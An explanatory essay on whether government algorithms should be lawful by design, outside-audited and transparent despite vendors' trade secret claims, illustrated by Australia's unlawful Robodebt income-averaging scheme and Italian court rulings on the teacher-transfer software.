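# Legality, outside audit and transparency as joint requirements for government algorithms

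## The three requirements and the trade secret objection

Public bodies use software to calculate welfare benefits, assign teachers to schools, flag claims for fraud checks and produce evidence for criminal trials. A government algorithm is the set of steps such software follows to turn facts about a person into a result on which the public body acts. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or largely settles, on behalf of that body. Legal scholars have argued since at least 2008 that governments should rely on such software only under certain conditions. The recurring ones are that the software must be lawful by design, open to inspection by outside auditors and transparent to the public. But private companies write much of the code and often treat it as a trade secret, so these conditions conflict with a legal protection that exists for sound reasons.

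### From fixed rules to statistical models

The simplest government algorithm is a fixed rule. Programmers take a provision of a statute, such as one that grants food assistance to households below a certain income, and write it as a chain of if-then conditions. The source code, which is the program in the form programmers write and read, contains every condition that can decide a case.

A statistical model has no such list. Its developers feed it records of past cases, and the software gives each feature of a case a weight based on patterns in those records. It uses these weights to predict, for example, how likely a claim is to be fraudulent or how much care a person will need. *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha, 2024) gives an example from Idaho, which used a formula of this type to set care budgets for disabled adults. The formula added or subtracted an amount for each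 recorded feature, but several amounts had the wrong sign, so needs that any caseworker would have expected to raise a budget lowered it. An entry for "other neurological impairment(s)" cut a budget by $8,095. Needing total support with laundry cut it by $4,201, and needing help with feeding cut it by $5,715.

Software can effectively decide a case even when an official has the final say. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), a law review article on American agencies, Citron sorts automated systems by the role people play in them. One program compares school enrolment lists with benefit rolls and signs children up for free lunches without human review. In other systems, such as those used for welfare benefits in Colorado, Texas, California and Florida, the software recommended a decision and an official made it. Citron found the same problems in both types. Part of the explanation may be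 automation bias, the tendency to presume the computer is right, which Citron also sees in officials who hear appeals.

Agencies often lack the staff to build these systems, so they usually hand the work to private firms, as Smuha notes. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay on open government, cites a study that counted 157 uses of AI in US federal agencies, nearly half of which came from commercial vendors or partnerships with them. That count is several years old and covers only one government. The division of labour also varies between equivalent systems. In Colorado, state employees wrote the tables of decision rules, while in Texas and California vendors built the systems alone. This difference matters for the trade secret objection because a company cannot easily claim that a rule written by civil servants is its own secret.

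### What each requirement demands

Legality requires a public body to have the legal power to act as it does and to apply the rule the law lays down. Software is lawful by design if, before it affects anyone, the law permits the body to use software for the decision and the rule in the code matches the rule in the statute.

The question of power is most pressing where a legislature has left room for judgment. If a statute says an official "may" grant something, Citron takes the word as a sign that automation is inappropriate, since the official has to weigh the case. Smuha gives the example of Belgian migration law, which lets people apply for a residence permit where "exceptional circumstances" justify it. The legislature chose a broad term so that officials could respond to situations nobody had foreseen, but a programmer would have to list those situations in advance. Even if a reasonable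 official might have reached every result the program produced, nobody would have exercised the judgment that the statute calls for.

Legislatures delegate power to agencies, agencies hire programmers, and programmers have to interpret a statute to code it. Citron regards this as a transfer of rulemaking power to people who have no authority to hold it. A claim on this ground would be hard to win in an American court, because the Supreme Court has placed only weak limits on delegation since the 1930s, though some state courts are stricter.

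Colorado's benefits system is an example of code that did not match the law. Citron reports that programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into it between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Another denied it to pregnant women. Some errors favoured claimants, such as giving food stamps to college students who did not work the twenty hours a week that federal law required. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. An application form can also conflict with the law. In 2005, Florida's online benefits application had no menu option for a relative applying on behalf of a child. Because the website was the only way to apply, the omission took away a right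 that state law gave.

Colorado had the power to run a benefits system but coded the wrong rules. Programmers can also faithfully code a policy that has no basis in law, as happened with Australia's Robodebt. A statistical model is harder to compare with the law because no line of code states the rule. Someone has to check the model's results against the law, or ask what legal reason there could be for each weight.

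The audit requirement calls for a third-party auditor, an examiner independent of both the public body and the supplier, such as a court expert, a researcher or a watchdog group. Some audits need only black-box access, which means the auditor can submit inputs to a system and see its outputs but not how it works inside. Citron proposes that independent policy experts write hypothetical cases with known correct answers, and that the agency run them through the software before launch, during its introduction and whenever the policy changes. Citron adds that it may be worth keeping the test cases confidential so that vendors cannot build a system that passes the test and fails elsewhere. Such tests cannot cover every situation, and an auditor who reads the source code can find errors that they miss.

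Transparency means telling the public or the person affected that an algorithm is in use and how it decides. Auditors and courts also receive information, but they can receive it in confidence. Each of these four audiences needs different material, so it helps to distinguish them.

The public needs to know that a system exists and what rule it applies. It usually relies on a right of access, a legal right to obtain documents that public bodies hold. The central question in Spain's BOSCO case was whether that right extends to source code. A person affected by a decision needs the reasons for it. Citron wants every system to keep an audit trail, a log of the facts and rules behind each step, so that the agency can use it to write a meaningful notice. An auditor needs more detail than the public or the affected person, and can promise to keep it confidential. A court needs enough information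 to review the decision before it, and can issue a protective order, which lets named people inspect confidential material but forbids them to share it.

An explanation meant for one audience does not meet the needs of the others. The Knight Institute essay observes that companies and many researchers have come to favour explanations for individuals, which a vendor can in theory provide without revealing any trade secrets. But a woman who is told why she lost her benefit still does not know how many other people lost theirs for the same reason, or whether the legislature ever approved that reason.

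### Why the argument joins them

The case for requiring all three together rests on what happens when one is missing. Openness does not make a rule lawful. The Dutch tax authority read the childcare allowance law as all or nothing, so a parent who had acted in good faith but could not document part of the costs had to repay the whole year's allowance. An algorithmic system let the authority pursue such cases on a much larger scale. The judges knew of this harsh reading. Smuha recounts that a parliamentary committee later found that the administrative justice system had helped to perpetuate it, "over and above what was prescribed by law". Families fell into severe hardship, and some lost custody of their children. Disclosure lets people challenge a rule, but the challenge may take years, and software keeps applying the rule while they wait.

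Without an outside audit, a government can publish one rule and unknowingly run another. Colorado's official rules were public, in statutes and regulations, but the code departed from them and administrators could not see that it had. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) attributes the wrong rules in the benefits systems of that period to mistake or inattention more often than to any other cause. This is perhaps the best reason for an outside audit, since an agency cannot disclose an error it does not know about. The agency's supplier has little incentive to look for errors either. Contractors did not adequately test the Colorado and Texas systems before launch, and Citron expects firms that compete on price to leave testing out of their bids unless the contract requires it. Idaho's reversed signs came to light only when the people whose budgets had fallen brought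 a class action.

If a government algorithm were lawful and audited but not transparent, the public would have to trust an audit report it could not see. Smuha describes the Belgian law professor Elise Degrave's attempts to obtain documents about OASIS, a tool that profiles citizens to detect social security fraud. One request was refused on the ground that the document might cause misunderstanding. On appeal, the body responsible for access to documents held that the transparency rules did not apply because the authority in question was not an administrative one. Although Degrave specialises in the subject, she could not find an official document that explained the tool. Someone OASIS had wrongly flagged would presumably do no better, and could hardly contest the result.

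These cases show that each requirement prevents a harm that the other two can miss, but not that every system must meet all three in full. Smuha says she chose examples in which algorithms endangered the rule of law, and Citron wrote about systems with serious problems. A program that books appointments at a town hall would probably not justify the expense of meeting all three in full.

Citron's article comes closest to containing the whole argument. American administrative law distinguishes rulemaking, in which an agency sets a general rule after inviting public comment, from adjudication, in which it applies the rule to one person after notice and a hearing. Citron argues that software does both at once without the safeguards of either. She therefore proposes audit trails and better hearings for individuals, and open source code with independent testing to replace the lost public comment.

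Pasquale (2015) brought the problem of secrecy to a wider readership with *The Black Box Society*, which deals more with Silicon Valley and Wall Street than with government. He calls for key decisions to be fair, nondiscriminatory and open to criticism, with transparency as only a first step. A year earlier, in *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) argued that regulators should be able to test automated scoring systems and that individuals should have a meaningful chance to challenge their scores. Both safeguards carry over easily to public bodies.

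The "by design" part owes most to the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt. Hildebrandt's *Legal Protection by Design* argues that societies should build legal protection, above all fundamental rights and the checks and balances of the rule of law, into the information systems they now depend on. Hildebrandt expressly rejects equating this idea with using technology to enforce administrative law. A system that enforced a statute perfectly but left no room to contest the outcome would fail Hildebrandt's standard.

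Smuha calls that danger "algorithmic rule by law", in which public power runs through a central technical system that a handful of people can change out of sight while the appearance of legality remains. Smuha lists five features: efficiency takes priority over values such as justice, coders gain the influence that trained officials used to have, the law is applied literally, accountability shrinks, and the infrastructure stays in place for whichever government comes next. Literal application bears directly on what it means for code to match a statute. When Indiana automated its welfare checks after 2006, the new process treated almost any slip by an applicant, even a missed phone call from a caseworker, as a refusal to cooperate, which meant denial. Requiring applicants to cooperate is unremarkable, but coding that rule so literally was disproportionate, and proportionality is part of legality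 in European law. Smuha goes beyond the three conditions and concludes that some decisions may be unfit for algorithms altogether.

### The trade secret objection

Citron's remedy includes publication of the source code, and this is where suppliers object. Their objection has a firm legal footing on both sides of the Atlantic. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), information is a trade secret if it meets three tests:

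- it is secret, in that people in the circles that normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it;
- it has commercial value because it is secret;
- the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Dubey (2026) explains in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* that the directive gave the member states their first common definition of a trade secret, where protection had previously varied a good deal between countries.

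American law uses nearly the same test. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), the section that governs federal trade secret law, the owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have independent economic value because it is not generally known. The definition dates from 1996 and explicitly includes "programs, or codes". The U.S. Congress's *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016*, which became law on 11 May, changed one part of it, so that the information must be unknown to others who could profit from it rather than to the public. The act's larger change was to let owners sue in federal court when someone misappropriates a secret connected with interstate or foreign commerce.

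A vendor's source code can pass both tests for a trade secret fairly easily. Giving an agency a copy does no harm if the contract requires the agency to keep it confidential. But an income limit enacted by a legislature is public knowledge, and a company cannot make it secret by including it in a program. The program's design may qualify, as may a statistical model's weights and the method that produced them. The objection is hardest to answer for a statistical model, because its weights are also the rule that the agency applies.

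The European Union directive's preamble gives economic reasons for protecting trade secrets. Fewer firms would invest in know-how if rivals could simply take it. Patents and copyright do not suit every kind of knowledge, and small companies rely on secrecy even more than large ones do. Protection also allows firms and research institutions to work together without losing the knowledge they contribute. Unlike a patent, though, a trade secret gives no exclusive right. A competitor who discovers the same thing independently, or takes apart a product it lawfully acquired, may generally use what it learns. The protection depends entirely on secrecy, and according to the preamble, a holder can never return to its earlier position after public disclosure.

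A company may spend years building a benefits system that it hopes to sell to several states. Citron, who opposes closed code, accepts that such a firm may fear that competitors will use its code and data models to offer something better. Freedom of information laws add to this fear because they normally let anyone obtain a document, whatever their motive. The Knight Institute essay reports that commercial enterprises now file the overwhelming majority of requests under the US Freedom of Information Act. A supplier that expects publication might charge more, hold back its best methods or not bid. How often this happens is an empirical question that advocates of disclosure need to answer.

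Some limits on the objection are in the directive itself. The directive does not affect European or national rules that require holders to disclose trade secrets, for reasons of public interest, to the public or to authorities that need them for their duties. It also treats acquisition and disclosure as lawful where other law requires or allows them, and its preamble gives statutory audits as an example. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, complained in Brookings' *Trade secrets shouldn’t shield tech companies’ algorithms from oversight* that the European and American laws fail to clarify exemptions for algorithms that companies build and governments use. Her complaint is partly right about the directive, which has no clause about government algorithms but has a general exception wide enough to cover them. The directive does not create a right of access, so whether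 a citizen, an auditor or a court gets access depends on other laws, which often have trade secret exemptions of their own.

The American Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, a broader category. In 2019 the Supreme Court interpreted that exemption more broadly. But under a 2016 amendment, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm from release. Vendors also have a defence that doesn't depend on trade secrets, because the act covers only records that an agency controls. If a government only licenses a program, the code may remain under the vendor's control and outside the act.

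Trade secrecy therefore conflicts most directly with publication, and much less with disclosure to an auditor or a judge. Schaake compares this to the recipe for Coca-Cola, which regulators can assess for its effects on health without printing it in a newspaper. Similarly, in lawsuits over stolen secrets, the directive allows the court to restrict documents to a small group, which should include at least one person from each party and the parties' lawyers. However, Citron objects to the trade secret exemption because an agency that withholds its code enforces laws no one can see, and an auditor's private report does not fully answer that objection.

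### Other grounds for secrecy

Governments also have their own reasons for keeping code secret, and Citron concedes security most readily. The American "No Fly" program, which matches air travellers against a list of suspected terrorists, might be exempt from a duty to publish code because the danger to the public could outweigh the benefit. This concession is narrow, and an independent board could still examine how often the program stops the wrong people.

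Another worry is that applicants who know how a system decides will game it by adjusting their answers. How serious this is depends on what the system measures. If a fraud model gives weight to an indirect sign of fraud, such as the timing of a claim, a dishonest applicant who knows this can avoid the sign and still commit fraud. With eligibility rules, however, people have a right to know the conditions for a benefit, and someone who arranges to meet them has usually just complied with the law.

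Personal data is the third common ground for refusing disclosure, and agencies have stretched it. In 2004 the Texas health and human services agency refused to release the data model of its benefits system, arguing that the code was merely a tool for handling client data. The state's attorney general agreed that disclosure would reveal confidential client information. Citron points out that the part of a program that holds the policy rules contains no client records, so an agency can release it without exposing anyone. The records used to train a statistical model are a harder case because they describe real people, and an auditor may need to see them to find out why the model treats a group badly.

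Agencies often combine such grounds with the commercial one. When researchers asked the London borough of Hackney about software that profiled families to find children at risk of maltreatment, the council withheld the operating manuals because the developer, Xantura, expected to sell the system. The council added that the manuals would be of limited use to the public while the project was still a pilot. That reasoning would prevent public scrutiny when mistakes are easiest to correct.

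## Australia's Robodebt: an unlawful rule applied by machine

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The system compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with the tax office's figures and turned many of the differences into debts. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, applied a simple formula to government data, and trade secrecy played no part. The formula was unlawful, and although critics were attacking it publicly by the end of 2016, the scheme lasted almost three more years.

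### Income averaging

Since July 2010, Australian law has applied the income test for welfare benefits to what a person earns each fortnight, as the Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* when he approved a class action settlement for people affected by the scheme. Someone with irregular work could therefore be entitled to a different amount every two weeks. Claimants reported their earnings fortnightly for this reason, but the tax office's annual totals did not show when in the year they had earned the money.

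Robodebt used income averaging, which divided a person's income for the year by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the figures. Some letters concerned work done years before, and many people struggled to find the payslips. If a person did not reply, or could not produce enough evidence, the system recalculated the benefit from the average and issued a debt notice. The department could then take the money from a tax refund or a bank account, and could add a penalty.

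To see what could go wrong, suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. A woman earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year and then loses her job. She claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing in them.

| For each fortnight on the benefit | Her actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
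| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction (half of anything above A$200) | A$0 | A$400 |
| Entitlement | A$600 | A$200 |
| Entitlement over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$2,600 |

She received A$7,800, the amount she was entitled to by law. Averaging puts her entitlement at A$2,600, which creates a false debt of A$5,200.

The method works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but for anyone else it can overstate or understate the debt. A claimant who hides A$400 of earnings in one fortnight and earns nothing in the next receives A$100 too much, but the average of A$200 is within the allowance, so the method finds no overpayment.

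Robodebt was unlawful because the department treated the average as proof. Under the declarations Murphy made, a debt decision was invalid if it rested only on averaged tax data, but an average could support a debt if other evidence showed that the person had earned a steady amount. Legality requires both the power to act and the use of the right rule, and Robodebt failed on the second. The department had the power to recover real overpayments, but it replaced the fortnightly test in the Social Security Act with its own. It also reversed the burden of proof, since a person who never answered the letter ended up owing money.

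### The efficiency case

The government had a real problem to solve. An older matching system, in full use since 2004, produced roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, but staff had time to investigate only about 20,000 of them, and leaving the rest unexamined cost taxpayers money. Robodebt could send 20,000 notices in a week. The government expected the 2015 budget package that contained it to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. That figure comes from the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, and the judge quotes the Commission's report at length in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

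Matching the two sets of records did find people who owed money. The class action had about 648,000 members, and the department had worked out the debts of roughly 202,000 of them largely from payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied. Murphy thought the claims of this smaller group would probably have failed at trial.

The tax data were useful as a lead. A lawful version of the scheme could have used software to find discrepancies, then had officials establish what each person had earned in each fortnight. That would have been much slower, and most of the projected saving presumably depended on skipping the officials' checks. Even without them, the actual return was modest. In September 2019 the agency put its spending on the programme at A$606 million and its recoveries at A$785 million, a gain of A$179 million before any refunds.

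### What Cabinet was told

Government lawyers saw the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, Human Services put the idea to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. Social Services' lawyers replied that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. According to LSJ, an Australian lawyers' magazine, Social Services kept raising the need for legislation through January and February 2015.

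A briefing in February passed this warning on to ministers. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed it and agreed that the departments should develop the plan. By 3 March the Cabinet proposal said that no legislation was necessary and that the way of assessing income would not change. It did not mention averaging. Cabinet's spending committee approved it on 25 March. The Royal Commission concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew of the earlier advice and did not ask why it had apparently been reversed.

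The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined the conduct of Morrison and five officials whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by Morrison.

Parliament might have passed a bill to permit averaging, but members would first have had to debate whether a yearly average fairly measures what a casual worker earned in a given fortnight. That debate never took place because the proposal left out averaging.

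### Why the outside checks failed

By January 2017 complaints about false debts were so widespread that Human Services paused the scheme to fix problems with its rollout and hired the consultancy PwC to help with operational issues. The scheme's legality was already in dispute when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry on his own initiative. This was the kind of outside review that advocates of auditing ask for.

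The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Social Services left the 2014 legal advice out of its first response to the Ombudsman. The department later provided the advice with a 2017 opinion that supported the scheme, and incorrectly said that Human Services had changed its plans for averaging since the first opinion. According to the Royal Commission, the 2017 opinion was wrong, and pressure on the lawyer who wrote it had influenced the result. Social Services also withheld the instructions behind the 2014 advice, which would have shown that the lawyers had been asked about essentially the same scheme. The anti-corruption body found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It referred neither Wilson nor Withnell for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

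In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law and with policy. He sensibly recommended that the department reassess debts, write clearer letters, warn people that averaging could be less accurate and help them gather evidence. But he treated averaging as a lawful method that needed better administration.

Deception explains only part of this. The Ombudsman eventually had two conflicting legal opinions, and neither department had satisfactorily explained the difference. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's view that he should have seriously considered getting advice from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own law office, or at the very least formally recommended that Human Services get an outside opinion. Human Services instead resumed the scheme, now with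 a favourable report from the Ombudsman.

A thorough audit of accuracy can still miss a fault of this kind. If an auditor had entered the details of the woman in the invented example, the software would have returned a debt of A$5,200, as its designers intended. A comparison of the code with the department's specification would have found no error, and a reader of the source code would have seen only a correct division by 26. Citron proposed that independent experts write test cases with known answers. Such tests would have exposed the problem only if the experts had taken those answers from the statute rather than from the department's policy.

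One outside body, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (since replaced), did consider the legal question. It heard appeals from people who disputed federal agencies' decisions, and by 30 May 2017 it had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 cases, according to Murphy. The government kept its method and did not appeal to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone.

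A claimant who won at the tribunal could escape a debt, but the department went on averaging other people's incomes. The public did not hear about these rulings because neither department appealed to the tribunal's second tier, which would have made the cases public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains. The Royal Commission found that Social Services "was shielded from the adverse publicity" as a result. Even Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, admitted to the commission that she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

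Robodebt therefore complicates the usual case for transparency. The public knew about averaging, although the department did not explain to people who received debt notices how it had calculated the sum. Publishing the source code would have added little. The useful documents were the 2014 legal advice and the tribunal's decisions, which no supplier had a commercial interest in keeping secret. An auditor with full access to the software would still have needed to ask which provision allowed the department to treat a yearly average as fortnightly income.

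### The end of the scheme

In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, found that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The scheme ended about two months later.

By then a test case was close to trial. Deanna Amato, a local government employee, had learned of an alleged debt only when the government took her tax refund of A$1,709.87 (Carney 2019). The welfare agency said she owed A$2,754 for student support paid in 2012. It had been writing to an old address and, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), added a penalty when she did not reply. On 27 November 2019 the government agreed to court orders in her favour. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* reported that the orders described the conclusion that she owed a debt as "irrational, in the requisite legal sense". Because the government conceded,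 no judge had to decide the point after a contested trial.

The class action showed that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected roughly A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In 2020 the government promised to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. Many people also told the court of their anxiety and their shame at being branded welfare cheats, and Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

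The first settlement, in 2021, added A$112 million. Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He thought a blunder was usually a more likely explanation than a conspiracy.

That assessment changed after the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two class members used them to challenge the first settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it. The government settled again before any court ruled on the claim, and Beach approved the new terms on 23 June 2026. In his view, any doubt in March 2015 that the scheme was unlawful had certainly gone by 2017.

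The second settlement is worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. People who repaid money on an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss. Those who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the government had collected, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the false debt harmed them. Claimants with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, and Beach expected the last of those payments by July 2028. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion, well above the A$1.7 billion the original package was supposed to save.

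Parliament passed a short law on these compensation payments in September 2026, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the law exempts the payments from tax and from the welfare income tests, so they will not reduce anyone's benefits.

The wider reforms deal mostly with the checks that failed. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations classed 18 of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations as directed at the tribunal, the Ombudsman and other oversight arrangements. These include a system for alerting departments to tribunal decisions that raise significant legal questions, and another for publishing social security decisions. The Australian Government, which counted 56 recommendations, accepted all of them at least in principle. By 2026 it had carried out those on the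 budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, a report on how agencies should learn from tribunal decisions, quotes Murphy's finding that the government could have avoided much of the hardship if it had heeded the tribunal or appealed.

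## Italy's teacher transfers: the courts' conditions for automated decisions

Robodebt's formula was public, and the dispute was over whether the law allowed it. In Italy the law on where to place teachers was fairly clear, but teachers could not find out how the education ministry's software applied it. Many who were posted far from home in 2015 and 2016 went to court. Between 2017 and 2019 the administrative judges set conditions for automated decisions. They also dismissed, in a single sentence, the argument that suppliers' confidentiality could limit disclosure. The government wrote the conditions into a legislative decree on public contracts in 2023, and parliament included similar principles in a 2025 law on artificial intelligence.

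### How the software placed teachers

A 2015 law known as *Buona Scuola* ("good school") set up a special plan to give teachers permanent posts, and a special national round of transfers followed in 2016. New recruits ranked all of Italy's provinces, and the law required the ministry to go down each person's list in order until it found a post. The ministry used software that took in the rules, the competition results and the list of vacancies, and drew up the placements. Galetta and Pinotti (2023), in *Automation and Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in the Italian Public Administration*, classify the software as an expert system, a program of if-then rules that people fix in advance.

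Teachers made 210,000 transfer requests in 2016, according to *Automating Society Report 2020* (Chiusi, 2020), which also cites the newspaper La Repubblica's figure of 10,000 affected teachers. The software moved some teachers from Puglia, in the south-east, to Milan, and two with autistic children from Calabria to Prato in Tuscany. The research group AlgorithmWatch reported a trade union's estimate of at least 5,000 wrong placements. Neither the newspaper's figure nor the union's comes from an audit.

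One group of teachers from the Bari area received permanent posts in September 2015. They had asked to teach in upper secondary schools, but the ministry offered them lower secondary posts in distant provinces and in subjects they had never taught. A few weeks later, in the next phase of the plan, teachers with lower scores in the same ranking got posts in their home province and their own subject. The Bari group complained that no official had looked at their cases and nobody had given them a reason.

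Some of the wrong placements may have come from a rule that anyone could read. In *When Geography Shapes Preferences*, Cavallo and Doğan studied the regular transfer system, in which teachers can ask for one school or for a whole municipality, district or province. The software first applies to each teacher's first choice. Each school provisionally accepts the teachers with the highest priority, and those it rejects are considered for their next choice in the following round. Under the national labour agreement, a teacher who names a particular school has priority there over a higher-scoring teacher who asked for the whole province, as long as the province has a vacancy elsewhere.

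Suppose a province has two schools with one vacancy each. Anna has 60 points and asks for either school, while Bruno has 40 points and asks only for the first. Bruno gets it, because Anna can still have the second. In a later round Carla, who has 80 points and has just missed a post elsewhere, applies to the second school and takes Anna's place. Anna now has no post in the province, although she has more points than Bruno, who keeps his.

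Cavallo and Doğan show that the rule systematically produces such outcomes. The education minister, Stefania Giannini, told parliament in September 2016 that about 3,000 teachers were going to court, compared with an average of 1,000 to 1,200 cases in earlier years. The 2016 round was a special procedure, so this flaw probably doesn't explain every wrong placement that year. Where it does, an auditor who compared the code with the labour agreement would have found no error.

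### The 2017 order to release the code

The teachers' union Gilda asked the ministry for the algorithm behind the 2016 transfers. The ministry handed over a memorandum by the supplier, HPE Services, that described the program's steps in plain Italian, but refused to release the source code. The ministry argued that code was not an administrative document and that the law protected software as an intellectual work.

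Gilda sued in TAR Lazio, the administrative court for the region around Rome. Judgment 3769 (TAR Lazio, 2017) rejected both grounds for refusing access. The software alone determined where each teacher would go, so the court considered it the administrative procedure itself. Italian access law covers documents that a public body holds and that concern an activity of public interest, even if private law governs the documents, so it did not matter that a company had written the program under contract. It also did not matter that most teachers cannot read code, because they could hire an expert.

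The judges accepted that the memorandum let an ordinary citizen understand how the program worked. But they said it was one side's statement and that only the source code could reveal programming errors. Colorado's experience supports them, since its published benefit rules did not reveal the incorrect rules in its code.

The court also accepted that the program was probably a protected work. It reasoned that copyright secures the author's income, and that Gilda could read and copy the code without exploiting it commercially. The union could use what it learned only to defend its members, and would be answerable to the software's owner for any other use. These limits resemble those in a protective order, except that the code went to the affected people's own representative.

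This reasoning is harder to apply to trade secrets, which, unlike copyright, lose their protection once published. The court did not have to address this problem. Nobody had notified HPE of the case, and its memorandum made no claim to the code. The ministry also produced no contract terms, so the judges presumed that the ministry held the economic rights, or at least that HPE did not.

The ruling also benefits fewer people than it might seem to. Under a right of access widened in 2016, anyone may ask for public documents, but the public body must refuse if disclosure would do concrete harm to commercial interests, including trade secrets. Gilda relied on an older right, dating from 1990, which is open only to people with a direct, concrete and current interest in the document. The court explained that this older right can reach deeper because fewer people have it. Teachers whom the software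 had moved could therefore get the code, but a journalist or a curious programmer would have had a weaker claim. (Spain's BOSCO case later raised the question of whether the general public should have such a right.)

Gilda gave the code to four engineers, whose findings appeared in a union statement carried by the local news site Molise Tabloid. One phase of the transfers was written in COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s, and the others in C. The engineers called the program bloated and confused for such a simple task. They also reported that lines of code, the technical specifications and the documentation on the database structure were missing, so they could not fully check how the program had moved teachers. The union had an obvious interest in the result, and old or clumsy code can still produce correct placements. The missing material is a more serious complaint, because even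 with a court order the engineers could not complete an audit.

### From rejection to conditional approval

In 2018 the same section of the Lazio court went further and rejected automation in such procedures altogether. It held that the ministry had carried out no real administrative activity because it had left everything to an "impersonal algorithm", and that the large number of teachers and provinces could not justify this. The judges said an algorithm could never secure the guarantees of Italy's 1990 law on administrative procedure, including the right to take part in the procedure and the duty to give reasons. The court repeated the passage in a May 2019 judgment, which appears in La Nuova Procedura Civile's *No all’utilizzo di algoritmi nei procedimenti amministrativi* (2019). Chiusi reports that the court warned of a "deleterious Orwellian perspective" in September that year.

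The court had a good point about reasons, since a teacher who doesn't know why she was sent to Milan can hardly argue that the decision was wrong, and a judge can hardly review it. But the court's conclusion would also have ruled out a simple program that sorted teachers by score and printed the reason for each placement. In 2017 the same section had readily accepted that software could make decisions in which officials have no discretion.

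The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, took a different approach in the Bari teachers' appeal. In its judgment of 8 April 2019, *Cons. Stato Sez. VI, Sent., n. 2270* (2019), the court said public bodies should generally be encouraged to automate procedures that involve large numbers of standard applications, verifiable facts and no discretion. Software is faster, and it removes the risk that a careless or dishonest official will interfere.

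The Council of State still ruled for the teachers. It held that the rule inside an algorithm is an administrative rule, which people make and the machine only applies, so it must be reasonable and proportionate like any other. The rule must also give a definite answer for every possible case, however unlikely, because a computer has no discretion to fill gaps. Officials must exercise their judgment when they design the program, and must keep testing and updating it.

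The judges found that nobody could understand how the software had assigned the posts, and that this alone made the procedure invalid. They added that the results appeared to conflict with the 2015 law, because experienced teachers had been sent to areas they had never requested while less senior teachers got the places they wanted.

The Lazio court largely ignored this judgment in its rulings of May and September 2019. The Council of State returned to the subject in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), which concerned the 2016 transfers. It dismissed the references to Orwell, calling for an approach that was "not emotional", and said that the 1990 law could not apply in every detail to automated procedures. But it upheld the result in the teachers' favour. The ministry had argued that the algorithm was simply its own instructions in mathematical form. The court replied that a public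 body must always prove that its software matches the law, and must at least explain the instructions it gave and how the program worked.

The December ruling is stricter on public bodies than the April one. In April the judges could point to specific breaches of the law, but in December they annulled the procedure solely for its lack of transparency. A ministry that cannot show how its software works will lose, even if every placement was correct. This gives ministries a strong incentive to keep proper records, and teachers do not have to prove an error in a program they have never seen.

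### The three conditions

The December judgment drew three principles from European data protection law. The first is that the algorithm must be knowable. People have a right to know when an automated process is making a decision about them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The Council of State wanted people to be able to find out who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, how it decides, which priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. The public body must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, in terms that citizens and judges can understand.

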